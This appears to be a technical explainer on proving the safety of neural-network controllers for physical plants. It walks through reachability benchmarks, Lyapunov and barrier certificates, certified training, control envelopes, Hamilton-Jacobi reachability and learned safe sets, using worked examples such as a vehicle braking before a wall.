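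Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 tasks from the 2025 competition and report that it solved 10. CORA solved eight, immrax seven and the other tools four each. Four of the 12 requirements are false, and to count as solving those tasks, a tool only had to compute the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true requirements. It failed to prove those for the quadrotor and the docking task, as did every other tool in the comparison.

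CLIPPER was much faster than the integer-programming tools. On a benchmark with a controller of three layers of 100 ReLU neurons, it took 0.7 seconds, while the two integer-programming tools took 562 and 984 seconds. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation tasks, probably because CLIPPER describes its sets as axis-aligned boxes, which are subject to the wrapping effect when these vehicles turn.

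On these benchmarks, CLIPPER never split on a neuron. Most of the error came from the plant. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven of them could switch anywhere in the computed sets, at least on the first pass. With a starting set this small, the number of neurons is a poor predictor of how hard the proof will be.

All these results are for a discretised plant. If the continuous plant changes at rate f(x), the discrete version jumps from x to x + f(x)δ, where δ is the length of the time step. A safety requirement can hold for one version and fail for the other. Four requirements are false in the discrete version, but CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the same three of them for the continuous one. CORA's proof for the continuous quadrotor also did not carry over to the discrete one. The comparison slightly disadvantages the competition tools, especially CROWN-Reach,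 whose code had to be changed to run in discrete time. It failed on the discrete version of adaptive cruise control, though it proves the usual version in 3 seconds.

### Networks designed for fast checking

Another approach is to choose an architecture that is easy to analyse. A *two-level lattice network* combines N linear functions in M groups. It takes the smallest value within each group, then the largest of those M results:

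f(x) = max over groups of (min over the linear functions in the group).

Suppose the output must never exceed c. It exceeds c exactly when every linear function in some group exceeds c at the same input. For each group, this condition is a set of linear inequalities, so one linear program can check whether any permitted input satisfies it. Checking all M groups therefore takes M linear programs, which can be solved in polynomial time for any number of inputs.

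Checking that the output never falls below c is harder. A violation requires every group to contain at least one function below c. This is an "and" of "or" conditions, like a 3-SAT formula, and the check can be just as hard when there are many inputs. With few inputs the check stays manageable, because the boundaries where the N functions equal c cut the input space into a limited number of regions. Two inputs and 64 functions give at most 2,081 regions, the same as for 64 ReLU neurons in one layer.

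VNN-COMP includes such networks with two inputs and up to 64 linear functions and 64 groups. The benchmark encodes them as ordinary ReLU networks so that general-purpose tools can read them. This takes up to 67 million parameters, nearly all of them zero, even though the 64 linear functions have only 192 coefficients.

Every continuous piecewise-linear function has a lattice form, so in principle the architecture can represent any of them. But converting an existing network could require an enormous number of linear functions, so it is more practical to train in this form from the start. Fast checking applies only to a single pass through the network, not to repeated steps of the control loop.

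### How much of the safe region these proofs cover

The starting sets in these benchmarks are tiny. The unicycle starts in a square 0.05 units wide, with its heading in a range 0.01 radians wide and its speed in a range 0.01 wide. CORA takes 8 seconds to prove that the unicycle reaches its goal from there. Covering a 10-by-10 area with such boxes, for every heading and for speeds from 0 to 3, would take about 7.5 billion of them. At 8 seconds each, that is roughly 1,900 years on one machine. This overstates the time needed, since some boxes could be larger, many computers could share the work, and a run could stop once it entered a region already proved safe. But the unicycle has only four state variables, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables.

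The quadrotor's starting set is even thinner. All its angles and rates of turn are exactly zero, so the set has no volume in 12 dimensions. A drone in flight is almost never in this set, because any tilt takes it out.

Larger networks shorten the time that a proof can cover. In an example similar to the vehicle and the wall, the only state variables are distance and speed, but the controller works from simulated camera images. Akinwande and colleagues describe earlier work on this example by Cai, Fan and Bak, who divided the states into 10,000 cells and used α,β-CROWN to bound several control steps at once. They could go no further than three steps, or 0.15 seconds of driving, before converting the result back into cells and losing precision. For one controller, simulation and proof left 3,868 cells undecided. Some cells can be proved safe without analyzing the network, because drag alone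 would stop the car before it reached the wall, even with no braking.

These proofs also cover only a limited time. The docking task runs for 40 seconds, and most of the others run for 10 seconds or less. The bounds grow as the tools run for longer, so every proof eventually fails, even for a safe loop. A computation of this kind can cover all future time if the set computed for step T fits inside the starting set and no set along the way contains a forbidden state. The same proof then applies again from step T, and so on indefinitely. The quadrotor proof can't be extended this way because the drone starts near altitude 0 and has to finish near 1. The starting set would have to be one that the loop keeps returning to, and finding such a set is a different problem from computing where a given set leads.

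## Proving safety for all time with Lyapunov and barrier functions

A *certificate* is a function that assigns a number to each state, chosen so that a condition on how the number changes over one step proves a property of all future steps. For a linear loop, solving one equation gave such a function, V(x) = xᵀPx, which falls at every step. No such equation exists for a network controller, so an engineer has to find the function another way and then check the condition at every state in a region.

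### Lyapunov functions on a box

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Most network verifiers work on boxes, so the engineer picks a box B around the target and a level ρ, and calls S the set of states in B where V is below ρ. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require two things of every x in S:

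V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and g(x) is in B.

Here g is one step of the closed loop and κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

S is invariant by induction. If x is in S, the next state g(x) is in B by the second condition, and V(g(x)) is at most (1 − κ)·V(x) by the first. That is below ρ, so g(x) is also in S, and the same argument applies to every later step. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the state also converges to the target. If S contains only allowed states, the loop is safe forever from every state in S.

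Consider the clipped controller from earlier. The plant is x′ = 2x + u, and the controller uses two ReLU neurons to clip u = −1.5x to between −1 and 1. With V = x², B from −2 to 2, κ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, S contains the states with |x| below 0.949. Up to |x| = 2/3, each step halves the state. Beyond that, the next state has size 2|x| − 1. The worst case is the edge of S, where |x| goes from 0.949 to 0.897 and V falls by just over 10 per cent. The conditions hold, so S is certified. Requiring the command to stay within its limits had certified only |x| ≤ 2/3, while the true region of attraction is everything strictly between −1 and 1.

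If the engineer had required V to fall everywhere in B, the check would have failed even though nothing is wrong with S, because the state moves from 1.1 to 1.2 and V rises. Several earlier methods imposed this stricter condition because their verifiers could only handle explicitly described regions. Yang and colleagues found that this made it impossible to certify a drone flying in a vertical plane, since a quick search always found a violation somewhere in the box. They instead have the verifier show, for every x in B, that either V(x) ≥ ρ or both conditions hold. The verifier can discard a piece of the box as soon as it proves either alternative there.

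The new condition also lets S reach the sides of the box. For example, a loop might multiply a two-variable state by 0.9 at every step, with B the square from −1 to 1 in each variable and V the squared distance from the centre. The older methods certify only the largest disc that fits inside the square, which has area π, while the new condition certifies the whole square, which has area 4. On pendulum and path-following controllers that other researchers had already trained, the new condition certified a larger region than the older methods did for the same network.

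A margin in the first condition leaves room for disturbances. Suppose wind or sensor noise can add at most ν to V at each step. From any state with V ≤ ρ, the next value is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν, which is no more than ρ as long as ν ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1, the disturbance can add up to a tenth of ρ at every step without pushing the state out of the set, provided the state also stays in B. Under such disturbances, the state may not settle exactly at the target.

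Li and colleagues describe two changes needed for plants in continuous time. V must fall fast enough along the motion, and wherever S touches a side of the box, the motion must not point out of the box. Their check also leaves out a small set around the target, because V and its rate of change both go to zero at the target and even a slightly loose bound would make the check fail there. Passing the check proves that every trajectory from S enters the small set in finite time and stays there.

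### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* h drops the requirement that the loop settle anywhere. It is negative at every forbidden state, and the set to certify is where h ≥ 0. In discrete time it is enough that, whenever h(x) ≥ 0,

h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x)

for some α between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is never negative, so the next state is also in the set. In continuous time the condition is that h falls no faster than αh. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it cannot cross.

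The two-neuron braking controller has a barrier function that can be written down. Let A(d) be the area under the controller's braking curve between the wall and distance d, and take

h(d, v) = 2A(d) − v².

While the vehicle moves at speed v, A(d) decreases at a rate of v times the current braking, and v² decreases twice as fast. These changes cancel in h, so h stays constant until the vehicle stops. Because h is negative past the wall, a vehicle that starts with h ≥ 0 cannot pass the wall.

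With b = 5, the area is 5d up to 30 metres from the wall and 152.5 from 31 metres on, so the certified set is v² ≤ 10d in the first range and v² ≤ 305 in the second. This is exactly the network's safe region. A Lyapunov function for a single target state would not have worked here, because the vehicle stops at different distances depending on where it starts.

This certificate was easy to find because the braking depends on one variable. With several inputs and hundreds of neurons, nobody can write down h by looking at the network.

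### Finding a candidate and checking it

Finding a certificate is separate from checking it, and only the check has to be trustworthy. A candidate from a textbook, a guess or another neural network is a proof if it passes a sound check.

For this reason researchers usually train the certificate as a network too, often together with the controller. Some of the conditions can be built in. Yang and colleagues write V either as a quadratic function or as

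|φ(x) − φ(x*)| plus a weighted distance from x*,

where φ is a network and x* is the target. Both forms are zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the weights are, so the verifier only has to check how V changes along the loop.

The checker can still contain mistakes. While comparing their verifier with an earlier one by Wu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found that the earlier implementation had skipped part of the box for a six-variable aircraft model. After they corrected the mistake, the original training method no longer produced a controller that passed.

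### Training on counterexamples

The usual way to find a candidate is *counterexample-guided* training. In the version by Yang and colleagues, it goes as follows:

1. Start with a controller network and a candidate V.
2. Search the box for states that violate the conditions, by starting at many random states and following the gradient towards larger violations.
3. Add these states to a growing list, and adjust the controller and V to reduce the violations on the list.
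4. Repeat until the search finds nothing, then run a full verifier.

Some earlier methods ran the full verifier in every round. A gradient search takes much less computation and was good enough to guide the training. But the search only samples, so the verifier still has to run at the end and may find violations the search missed.

Training can meet the conditions by raising V above ρ almost everywhere, which shrinks S until there is almost nothing to certify. To keep S large, the method penalises the networks when V exceeds ρ at chosen states that the engineer would like to stabilise.

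After training, α,β-CROWN searches for the largest level ρ that it can prove. It took 33 seconds to check a pendulum controller and 1.1 hours to check one for the planar drone, which has six state variables. It took 8.9 hours on a harder version of the drone problem, in which the controller receives only lidar readings and a second network estimates the state from them. That certificate must cover the estimation errors as well as the true state, which makes eight variables. Yang and colleagues describe it as the first formal certificate of its kind for a controller that does not observe the full state.

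### Training on the verifier's own bounds

A network can satisfy the conditions at every state and still be slow to verify if the verifier's bounds on it are loose. *Certified training* addresses this by using the bounds as the training objective. The verifier computes linear bounds from the weights with ordinary arithmetic, so a training program can calculate how each weight affects the bounds and adjust the weights to tighten them.

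The bounds would be too loose to be useful over the whole box, so Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on pieces of it. After each pass, they halve every piece where the bound doesn't rule out a violation, cutting along the dimension that lowers the loss most. For the planar drone, the number of pieces grew from 46,336 to 29 million. By the end, the bounds proved 95.6 per cent of them without further splitting, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved the rest. It started from the pieces used in training, so it didn't have to repeat those splits.

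The table compares the two training methods. Each percentage is a certified volume, which Shi and colleagues estimated on a grid, divided by the volume of the box.

| Plant | State variables | Trained on counterexamples | Certified training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 41% in 33 s | 88% in 2 s |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 27% in 94 s | 52% in 5 s |
| Planar drone | 6 | 0.06% in 1.1 hours | 1.0% in 49 s |
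| Planar drone with lidar | 8 | 0.0007% in 8.9 hours | 0.11% in 48 min |

The times above are for verification only. For the pendulum with the strong motor, training and verification together took 1.7 minutes with certified training and 8.9 minutes with the older method. For the planar drone with full state information, certified training was so much slower that it raised the total from 1.2 hours to 1.5. For the lidar version, it cut the total from 9 hours to 2.8. Without the saved pieces, the verifier had not finished the lidar version after 12 hours.

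The small percentages make the results look worse than they are, because a box that covers 1 per cent of a six-dimensional volume can still be 46 per cent as wide as the original along every axis. The original box may also contain states that no controller could bring back, so covering all of it may be impossible.

The networks' small size is a more serious limitation. All the controllers have eight neurons per hidden layer, and those for the drones have a single hidden layer, whereas the quadrotor controller in the reachability competition has 192 neurons and 12 inputs. The verifier examined 12 pieces for the pendulum with the strong motor and 2.7 billion for the drone with lidar, so I don't expect the same method to work for 12 variables without a new idea. Shi and colleagues list low dimension as a limitation and suggest splitting on neurons as well as on the state.

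### Certificates from sums of squares

Another kind of checker finds the certificate and proves it valid in one calculation. Korda's method shows that an expression is at least zero by rewriting it as a sum of squares, which is never negative, plus terms whose sign is already known.

A ReLU suits this approach because polynomials describe it exactly: y = max(x, 0) means that y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0. Consider the loop x′ = y/2 with V = 2x². For stability it is enough that V falls by at least x² at each step, which comes down to showing that x² − y²/2 is never negative. This can be written as

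x² − y²/2 = (x − y/2)² + (y/2)² − y(y − x).

The last term is zero and the others are squares, so the proof is complete. It holds for every x and requires no box or splitting.

For larger loops, we can search for V and the squares together by solving a semidefinite program. V can depend on the neurons' outputs as well as the state, so its formula can differ between linear pieces of the network. The plant has to be polynomial, and functions such as tanh must be approximated first.

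Korda tested the method on systems with up to 50 state variables and on networks with several hundred neurons, but not both at once. The solver took 46 seconds for a system with 50 variables and a network with 10 neurons, and 59 seconds for 10 variables and 500 neurons. It took about as long for 30 variables and 200 neurons. Larger combinations failed because setting up the problem alone took more than two hours. Depth was less of an obstacle, as the solver took 16 seconds for a system with 10 variables and a network with 30 layers of 20 neurons.

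The method certified every stable loop in these tests using only quadratic functions, which is encouraging and more than the theory predicts. But the plants were linear, and both the plants and the networks were random matrices, which Korda had scaled to make the loop stable. A trained controller on a nonlinear plant could be much harder to certify. Compared with α,β-CROWN, the method handles far more state variables but fewer kinds of plant.

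Korda also proves that a polynomial certificate exists on any bounded region if the loop is stable in a sufficiently strong and smooth sense, though the proof does not give the certificate's degree.

### Checking neural barrier functions

When the barrier function is itself a network, the continuous-time condition involves its gradient, so the checker has to bound the gradient as well as the output. The gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer, whose entries change with the state. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds these products with linear functions and combines them with linear bounds on the plant. The method divides the state space into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions). If the bounds on a simplex prove neither that the condition holds nor that it fails, the method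 splits the simplex at the midpoint of its longest edge and checks both halves.

They compared this with dReal, a general-purpose solver for formulas about real numbers, on identical networks with tanh neurons:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Linear bounds | Simplices examined | dReal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
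| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | no result |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | no result |

Where both methods finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster, on an old consumer graphics card. Even among the four runs with the same network size (two layers of 64 neurons), times differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

All six plants have between two and four state variables, and none has a neural network as its controller. Four of them have no command to choose. For the other two, the check shows that at every state in the set, some permitted command satisfies the barrier condition. The condition is linear in the command, so if the permitted commands form a polytope, the best one is always at a corner, as Li and colleagues point out, and the checker only has to consider the corners. This check certifies a safe set for the plant, but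 a certificate for a particular network has to use the command that the network gives.

### Reusing a proof about the plant

For some plants, engineers already have a proof that a family of control decisions is safe. In the wall example, a controller that reads the distance continuously may issue any command while v² < 10d, as long as it brakes fully when v² = 10d. A rule like this, which permits many commands at most states, is called a *control envelope*. If a network's commands always stay within the envelope, the envelope's safety proof also covers the network.

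Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn this idea into a method called VerSAILLE. It uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving statements about systems that combine programs with differential equations. The method starts from an envelope already proved safe in this logic and the invariant set used in the proof. From these it derives a formula stating which commands are acceptable in each state. A verifier then has to show that the network satisfies the formula at every state in the invariant set.

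This property concerns only the network's output. But unlike the braking property checked earlier, it comes from a proof about the closed loop, so a network that has it is safe.

The two-neuron network fails the test because it coasts at 40 metres and 20 metres per second, where the envelope requires full braking. It passes if the speed is capped at √300, about 17.3 metres per second, because it brakes fully within 30 metres and the envelope allows coasting farther out. When it starts more than 31 metres away, the network's true limit is about 17.5 metres per second. The test gives a lower limit because it covers every state in the set, including some that this network would never reach from farther away.

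Envelopes for real plants contain nonlinear terms such as v², but fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions. A second method, Mosaic, breaks the formula into simpler queries and replaces the nonlinear terms with linear approximations that an existing verifier can handle. If the verifier reports a possible violation, Mosaic finds the surrounding region on which the network is linear and checks that region with exact arithmetic. This keeps the overall check sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks.

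Teuber and colleagues applied the two methods to adaptive cruise control, steering under uncertainty and vertical collision avoidance for aircraft. For collision avoidance, they proved safety over unlimited time in some scenarios. For the others, which were unsafe, the tool listed every region of states where the network's advice breaks the rule. Engineers can use this list to retrain the network or to decide where a fallback controller should take over.

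This approach requires the difficult reasoning about the plant only once. After retraining, only the check on the network has to run again. But someone must already have found and proved an envelope, and a network that breaks the envelope's rules may still be safe for a reason those rules don't cover.

### Can network controllers be certified?

Researchers have certified, for all future time, neural networks that fly simulated drones in a vertical plane and others that give collision-avoidance advice. People sometimes say that neural-network controllers cannot be certified, but as a general statement this is wrong. The undecidability results rule out a method that works on every loop, and researchers do not claim that any of these methods does.

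A weaker version of the claim is better supported. The largest systems certified by training on counterexamples or verified bounds have eight state variables, and their controllers have very few neurons. Most of these results also come from training the controller and the certificate together. Certifying a large finished network that cannot be changed is much harder, and none of the evidence here suggests that it will usually work.

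A failed proof attempt does not show that a controller is unsafe, because the candidate function may have had the wrong shape. For the stable linear cart, suppose we try the squared distance, V = x1² + x2². From (0.5, 0.5) the cart moves to (1, −0.125), and V rises from 0.5 to about 1.02. This V fails on every ellipse, box or level set that contains such states close to the target, even though the cart settles from every starting state and another quadratic function proves it. With networks, a proof can also fail because of a loose bound, a time limit or a poor choice of κ. Showing that the controller is unsafe requires an actual trajectory into a forbidden state, not just a state where V rises.

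States outside a certified region may still be safe. A quadratic V can only certify an ellipsoid, or the part of one that lies in the box, and the true safe region may have a very different shape. Treating every state outside the certified region as dangerous is safe, but it may rule out much of what the controller can do.

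## Safe sets that do not depend on the network

Most of the certificates described so far apply to only one network, so an engineer who retrains it has to run the proof again. An alternative is to find the states from which some controller could keep the plant safe. In the mathematics, "some command within the limits" replaces "the command π(x)". The resulting set depends on the plant, the command limits and the allowed set, so it stays the same when the engineer retrains or replaces the network.

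Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022) use both kinds of set in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. They compute the states from which some permitted command leads into an obstacle in one step, which requires only the plant and the command limits. They also over-approximate the set of states from which the network's own command does so, because that set is intractable to compute exactly.

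For example, with b = 5, a speed of 20 metres per second and one command per second, the vehicle approaching the wall covers 20 metres between commands if it coasts and 17.5 if it brakes fully. Whatever the command, it will not hit the wall within that second from 25 metres away, and it will from 15 metres. The outcome depends on the controller only between 17.5 and 20 metres.

A safe set guarantees only that a good command exists at every state in it, and the network may still choose a bad one. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) first compute a chain of sets along a planned route, such that from each set some command leads into the next under any disturbance within its bounds. They then train a network to follow the chain. They prove the guarantee about the sets, but their guarantee about the network is only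 statistical. An unverified network therefore needs a backup controller or a filter as well as a safe set, to supply a good command when the network doesn't.

### Formulas and rules from experts

The easiest safe set to obtain is one that an engineer can write down, such as the stopping-distance formula v² ≤ 2bd, which took only a few lines to prove safe. But the proof assumes that the values of b and the wall's position are correct. If b is 4 instead of 5 because the road is wet, a vehicle at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40, and checking the algebra will not reveal the mistake.

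Experts also supply rules that sound like safe sets but are not. For example, the rule that the vehicle must never exceed 20 metres per second or pass the wall describes only an allowed set. That set includes the vehicle from the first example, which is 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second and cannot stop in time. Lowering the speed limit doesn't fix this. Even at 1 metre per second the vehicle needs 10 centimetres to stop, so any limit above zero allows some states from which a crash is unavoidable.

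A better rule makes the speed depend on the distance. Suppose the expert keeps the limit of 20 and adds a two-second rule, d ≥ 2v. Every state that satisfies both rules can be saved, because v² ≤ 20v ≤ 10d, but these states still do not form a safe set. A vehicle that starts 40 metres away at 20 metres per second and brakes fully will, one second later, be 22.5 metres away and moving at 15 metres per second, a speed at which the rule requires 30 metres. It will still stop in time, but no command could have kept it in the set. Full braking lowers 2v by 10 metres per second every second, while the distance falls by v, so a vehicle at the minimum distance can keep to the rule only at speeds up to 10. If the speed limit is lowered to 10 metres per second, the two rules together do define a safe set.

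Aviation has similar rules. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads that its designers permit. An aircraft in a steep dive just below its maximum speed is inside the envelope, but it may exceed the limit before the pilot can pull out. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the five-mile horizontal separation that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires between aircraft en route. Two airliners 5.1 miles apart, flying towards each other at 500 miles per hour each, satisfy the rule for only about another third of a second. Experts set the rule, and it is a reasonable choice of what to forbid, but how early the aircraft have to start turning depends on the aircraft and has to be calculated.

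### Removing the states that cannot be saved

The standard calculation starts from the allowed set and works backwards. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) writes one round of it as

Ω ← Ω ∩ {x : f(x, u) is in Ω for some permitted u}.

Each round removes the states from which every command leads out of the current set Ω. This can leave other states with no command that keeps the system in Ω, and the next round removes those. If a round removes nothing, every remaining state has a command that keeps the system in the set, so the set is safe. It is also the largest safe set, because no round can remove a state that belongs to any safe set.

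For the cart on its track, one round produces the hexagon found earlier, and the next removes nothing. For some other plants, the rounds never end. One example is x′ = 2x + u, with u between −1 and 1 and x allowed between −2 and 2. If Ω is the set of states with |x| ≤ r, some command keeps the next state in Ω only if |x| ≤ (r + 1)/2. Successive rounds therefore lower the bound from 2 to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it.

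Stopping early would leave unsafe states in Ω. After three rounds, Ω still includes x = 1.125. Even with the best command at every step, the state then moves to 1.25, 1.5, 2 and finally 3, which is outside the allowed set. In general, the set after k rounds contains the states that can stay within the limits for k more steps, but safety requires staying within them indefinitely.

The calculation can also start from a set already known to be safe and work outwards. For this plant, x = 0 is such a set, because u = 0 keeps the state there. The states that can reach 0 in one step are those with |x| ≤ 0.5, the states that can reach that larger set in one step are those with |x| ≤ 0.75, and so on.

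| Round | Bound on \|x\|, working inwards | Bound on \|x\|, working outwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 1.001 | 0.999 |

Both columns converge to the largest safe set, |x| ≤ 1. But every set in the last column is safe, as *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) points out for linear plants in general, so an engineer can stop after any round and use the result.

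When the plant and the limits are linear, every set in the calculation is a polytope. The result is then exact for the model, so the engineer has to justify only the model and the limits. However, the polytopes can become very complicated.

For nonlinear plants, one option is to divide the state space into cells and remove whole cells. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) does this at once for all ReLU controllers whose linear pieces have coefficients within given bounds. The method sorts the possible linear rules into groups and computes where each group can take each cell. If every group might take some state in a cell to an obstacle, the method discards that cell. The remaining cells form the region of safe starts, which is fixed before training begins. Training then adjusts the weights so that the network uses only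 the groups that are safe in each cell, which makes the finished network safe by construction.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the most general of these methods, stores a number V(x) for each state x instead of just whether the state is safe. Let c(x) be the margin at x, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle. V(x) is the smallest margin the plant will ever have if it starts at x and is controlled as well as possible. The largest safe set contains exactly the states where V is zero or more.

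*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) derives V for the wall by hand, as the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, d − v²/(2b). At 20 metres per second the braking distance is 40 metres, so V is 20 when the vehicle is 60 metres from the wall, and it can stop 20 metres short. At 30 metres V is −10, and the vehicle can't stop in time.

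When no formula exists, a program starts with V = c at every point of a grid and repeats the update

V(x) ← the smaller of c(x) and the best V(f(x, u)) over all permitted u.

This is the same backward recursion, but it computes margins instead of set membership. (The continuous-time version uses the slope of V instead of the next state.) To account for disturbances such as wind, the program finds the worst disturbance for each command, then chooses the command with the best worst-case result. This assumes that the wind responds to each command in the worst possible way, which is pessimistic, but it means the result holds for any wind within the assumed bounds.

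Bansal and colleagues note that the method also provides a controller, because the command that gives the best value at each state keeps the plant in the safe set. The engineer supplies the plant model, the command limits, the bounds on the disturbance and the allowed set. The sign of the exact V provably separates the states from which the plant can be kept in the allowed set from those where it can't. A grid only approximates V, so a computed value just above zero doesn't prove that a state is safe without an error bound.

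The main problem is the size of the grid. With 100 points along each dimension and four bytes per point, the requirements are as follows:

| State variables | Grid cells | Memory for one copy of V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 40 gigabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes |

This matches the limits people report in practice. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) calls grid methods intractable beyond about five dimensions, and Derajić puts the limit at five or six. A drone with 12 state variables is far beyond what grid methods could handle on any foreseeable computer.

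Some plants can be split into smaller parts. Bansal and colleagues describe how to compute such sets this way for a drone model with 10 variables, which would need 10²⁰ cells on a single grid. Another option is to train a neural network to approximate V, which Derajić does for systems with up to 13 state variables. The search that generates the training data tries only the corners of the set of permitted commands, which is enough for the same reason as in the earlier barrier check.

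This brings back some of the original difficulty, since a network now describes the safe set. Derajić states that a learned safety function is not a certificate, because a small error near the edge of the set can make an unsafe state appear safe. The program can prevent some of these errors. V can never exceed the current margin c, so the network learns only the difference c − V, and the program never lets that difference go below zero. The resulting set then excludes every state already inside a known obstacle, however inaccurate the network is. But in the wall example the difference is the braking distance, and if the network underestimates it, the set will include states from which the vehicle can't stop.

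### Sets learned from demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can write down the allowed set. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over. An expert driver can avoid such terrain without being able to define it. *Inverse constraint learning* tries to recover the rule from the expert's driving. It compares the states the expert visits with those that a controller pursuing the same goals without the rule would visit. If the expert keeps avoiding states that would have been useful, the method infers that they are forbidden.

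Suppose the expert is driving through a forest. Qadri and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the method learns all the states from which hitting a tree is unavoidable, not just where the trees are. An expert who never crashes never enters those states, so the demonstrations look the same whether the rule forbids only the trees or also the states just in front of them. The remaining states are the largest safe set, which the method finds without anyone solving for it.

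Qadri and colleagues tested the method without the ideal conditions of perfect optimisation and demonstrations that cover every safe state. They used a simulated car with three state variables and one round obstacle. The demonstrations were about 200 routes driven by expert controllers, which were trained by reinforcement learning and knew where the obstacle was. The learned sets resembled those from a Hamilton-Jacobi solver with eight million grid cells. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to places with too few demonstrations.

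A demonstration that ends with the vehicle safely at rest proves that a controller could keep the vehicle safe from any state along it by replaying the expert's commands, at least when the plant responds the same way each time. This proof covers only the states the vehicle passed through. For a linear plant with convex limits, every weighted average of demonstrated states is also safe, because mixing two demonstrations in fixed proportions gives another valid one. For other plants, extending the proof to the states in between takes dense data and bounds on how fast the plant's and the controller's behaviour can change from one state to the next. *Failing with Grace* (Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos, 2021) notes that such bounds are hard to obtain in practice.

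Everything else depends on the assumption that the expert avoided a state because it was dangerous, not because it was out of the way. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes how the method marks safe states as forbidden when this assumption is wrong, which makes the safe set smaller than necessary. A smaller set reduces performance but not safety. The dangerous error is for the classifier to generalise too far and accept a state from which the system cannot be kept safe. A good score on test data makes this error less likely but cannot rule it out.

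A learned set also depends on the plant that the expert was driving. Qadri and colleagues show that a constraint learned from a sluggish vehicle makes an agile one needlessly cautious. Applying a constraint learned from an agile vehicle to a sluggish one has worse consequences if an engineer uses the learned set directly as a safe set. Demonstrations in a car with b = 5 suggest that 20 metres per second is safe at 40 metres from the wall, but a loaded truck with b = 2.5 needs 80 metres to stop from that speed. Changing the brakes therefore requires a new safe set, even though changing the network does not.

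### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Computing a safe set can also be intractable. The grid for a 12-variable drone is too large to store, and the problem is hard even for linear plants. *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (Villanueva and Houska, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always decide whether a polytope described by linear inequalities is a safe set for a given linear plant. Computing the largest safe set exactly is at least as hard.

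Their construction is short. The state has two halves, p and q. At each step p becomes zero and q becomes p minus a weighted average of some fixed points, with the command choosing the weights. The candidate set contains every p in a cube, with q = 0. To stay in it, the command has to produce a weighted average exactly equal to p. The set is therefore safe if and only if every point of the cube is a weighted average of the fixed points, and Freund and Orlin showed in 1985 that this type of containment question is coNP-complete. (In a coNP problem, every "no" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a corner of the polytope from which no command works.)

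The objection is correct about the largest safe set, but a smaller one is enough for a safety proof. A verifier must work with the network it is given, whereas a designer can choose a safe set that is easy to check. For example, if the designer describes the polytope by its corners instead of its sides, the check takes polynomial time. The designer only needs to find, for each corner, a command that works there, by the same averaging argument as for the cart's hexagon.

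Working with corners becomes impractical in high dimensions, since a box with 20 variables has 40 sides but over a million corners. Fiacchini and Alamir (2017), in *Computing control invariant sets is easy*, avoid using corners. They pick a simple set, such as a box around the target, and look for a number N such that the plant can start anywhere in the box and be back in it after exactly N steps. The plant may leave the box on the way, so they add the states that can reach the box in 1, 2, and up to N steps, along with all weighted averages of these. The result is a safe set for the command limits, and it remains safe when shrunk to fit inside the allowed set. A linear program can test a sufficient condition for the return without computing the complicated polytopes involved. For a plant with 20 state variables and 10 inputs, this took less than two seconds.

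An even simpler approach is to choose a controller first and use a set that it keeps invariant. The cart's ellipse is one such set. In the wall example, a designer who plans on using only half the available braking gets the set v² ≤ bd, and the same proof applies.

These safe sets exclude some states that are actually safe, which leaves the controller less room to operate. With b = 5, the half-braking rule makes a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second start slowing down 80 metres from the wall, although it could safely wait until 40 metres. The most extreme choice is a set containing only states where the robot is standing still away from every obstacle. Derajić notes that this is valid for a robot that can stay stopped, but a planner that must end every plan in such a state must always plan to be nearly at rest within a few seconds.

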